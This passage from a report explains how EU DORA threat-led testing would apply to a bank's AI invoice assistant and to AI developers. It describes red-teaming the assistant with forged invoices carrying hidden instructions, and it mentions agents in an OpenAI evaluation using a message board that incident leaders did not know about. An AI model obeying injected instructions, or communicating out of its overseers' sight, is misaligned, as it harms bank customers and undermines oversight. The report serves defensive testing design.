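If a supplier is in scope, DORA makes the bank responsible for securing its participation. Contracts for services that support critical functions must also require the supplier to cooperate in these tests. The model company therefore has to take part if the assistant is in scope and the bank classes the model as a service that supports payments. Because this duty comes from the company's contract, a bank that bought the model on standard terms might have to renegotiate before it could comply.

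"Taking part" can range from naming a contact to letting testers attack the model company's servers. In the invoice scenario, the testers reach the model only through the assistant, so the model company would mainly need to allow their prompts and keep the bank's account open. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) lets suppliers choose their own member of the control team. The model company could appoint a manager who can prevent a suspension, without telling its abuse-monitoring staff about the test, so that they count among the defenders.

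An attack on the model company's servers could endanger customers outside banking. For such cases DORA allows a pooled test, in which several banks test a supplier they share. The bank and the supplier must agree to this in writing. The supplier then hires an external tester, and one designated bank directs the work. At least one scenario must include the supplier's underlying systems. The result counts as a threat-led test for every participating bank, but each bank assesses its own risks and remains responsible for complying with DORA.

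If 12 banks used the same model and each ran a 12-week simulated attack on its provider, one after another, the provider would be under attack for 144 of the 156 weeks in a three-year cycle. A single pooled test would be far less disruptive and could also cover the separation between customers, which no bank can test alone.

The arrangement's weaknesses are that more people have to keep the secret and that the supplier signs the contract with the tester. The supplier's influence over selection and payment would count against the tester on the four-part scale of independence, though having a bank direct the test helps. Pooled tests may also be hard to obtain, because the ECB will consider them for the banks it supervises only in exceptional cases, when a bank proposes one and the supplier is willing.

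### A test plan for the assistant

The bank should test a copy of the assistant to find out how often it obeys hidden instructions. Threat-led testers can't make the hundreds of attempts this takes because they have to stay unnoticed, and they would be experimenting on the system that real customers use. The bank should save the live test for questions about its staff and defences.

| Test | Where | Who | When |
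|---|---|---|---|
| Scans of servers and packages | Live system | The bank's staff | Monthly and after changes |
| Known attack prompts | Copy | An automated tool, with staff checking its scores | After any change to the model, system prompt, filters or tools |
| Model red teaming, including at least 600 attempts with forged invoices | Copy, with a separate account at the model company | A contracted firm with a machine-learning engineer, a statistician and a fraud investigator | Before launch, and after a new model version or tool |
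| Penetration test of the document store, orchestration software and payment tool | Copy, with a simulated payment network | A contracted firm with the source code | Before launch, then at least yearly |
| Threat-led test | Live system | An external red team and a threat intelligence provider | About every three years |
| Tests of the model company's servers | The company's own systems | The company's testers, or a pooled test | The bank reviews the results yearly |

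To protect customers, the bank should look for two flaws in the copy and fix them before any live attack begins. If the document store gives one customer's letters to another, a forged invoice that testers upload to a live account could appear in a real customer's conversation. If the payment tool also accepts unconfirmed requests, that customer could lose money.

It should still assume that something could go wrong. The invoice should name an account at the same bank that the control team manages, and ask for no more than €1. Any payment made by mistake would then be small, easy to return and unlikely to reach the payment network that other banks share. The testers should never edit the live tariff page, because every customer can see it. They can test whether an employee could change it by showing that they have permission to save, without saving anything.

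Test prompts also go through the same account at the model company as real customers' conversations. A burst of them could slow those conversations or use up the account's limit, so the plan needs a cap on prompts per hour. Testers may come across real letters, so the bank should decide beforehand who checks whether it has to report a data breach.

The testers play the customers, because sending forged invoices to real people would deceive them without their consent and might break the law. The ECB asks for legal advice on methods such as collecting data about customers or using invented identities. Since no real customers take part, the test can show whether the bank notices the fraud, but not how many customers would upload the invoice.

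### What AI changes about the result

The law has few rules on the tools a red team uses, and those tools are changing quickly. In CREST's November 2026 survey, 81% of providers had gone beyond experimenting with AI in threat-led tests. The most common uses were writing reports and assessing results, followed by reconnaissance. Help Net Security reports that 65% expected AI to support at least 40% of their tasks within a year.

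The regulated providers that answered CREST's question about autonomy all keep people in control of the testing. This is sensible on a bank's live systems, but it affects what the test shows. Suppose an attack takes an AI agent two hours, and the testers add ten hours by reviewing each step first. If the bank's staff react eight hours after the first step, they stop the simulated attack four hours before it would have finished. A criminal who let the agent run freely would have finished six hours before the staff reacted. CREST recommends recording such changes to the test conditions and considering how they affect the conclusions. The bank's test report could give both the total time and the time spent waiting for approval.

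AI may also make the imitation of particular attackers less accurate. CREST warns that biases in models could introduce generic patterns and make different attackers look alike. That would undermine a threat-led test, which is meant to show how the bank would fare against its most likely attackers. Among providers that use AI to imitate attackers, 86% reported better accuracy and realism, but they were judging their own work. A tester should be able to point to the threat intelligence behind each technique, especially if an AI system suggested it.

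The Commission's lists of what the testers' report and the attestation must contain don't mention AI. The bank can use the contract to require testers to report their use of AI, including which tools they used, what the tools did and when people intervened. The contract should also specify what data the tools may receive, since 92% of the providers thought that sending a client's information to an external AI service needed the client's explicit approval. A separate clause should cover cloned voices and synthetic video. Testers can use these to check whether help-desk staff verify callers, but the deception may distress employees.

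### What would carry over to AI developers

Organisations outside finance can use the ECB's framework, and an authority could extend it to other sectors, such as telecommunications. An AI developer could commission such a test voluntarily to find out whether someone could steal its model weights. The flag could be a dummy file with the same protection as the weights, so nobody would have to move the real weights. The security staff would not know about the test, and 12 weeks would give the testers time to work slowly enough to avoid setting off obvious alarms.

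The division of roles would also be useful, with a small control team that had the authority to stop the test and an outside test manager who reviewed the risks before it started. Developers could divide roles the same way in cyber evaluations of their models. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI resumed its evaluations before the leaders responsible for incident response knew about the agents' message board. An outside manager might have asked for an explanation before the evaluations resumed.

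Other parts of the scheme fit AI developers less well. DORA bases the scope on functions whose failure would harm a financial firm or its services. A developer's services could run normally while its model helped someone plan a cyber-attack, so a scope based on critical functions would miss one of the main dangers. Tests of what a model can do also have no defenders to surprise, and they should be run in an isolated environment, not on live systems.

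Testing every three years is too infrequent for a model that its developer will replace within months, though it may be acceptable for the buildings and networks that protect the weights. The requirement for five references would exclude many of the people who know most about attacking models, unless they joined a team with conventional testers.

The authority's power is the hardest part to copy. The ECB can select a bank, reject its choice of testers and require it to repeat a test, and it supervises the bank long after the test. A developer that commissions a threat-led test voluntarily can narrow the scope or stop the test when the findings become embarrassing. Until a regulator has similar powers over AI developers, an outside reader would need to know who approved the scope and whether the developer changed it during the test.
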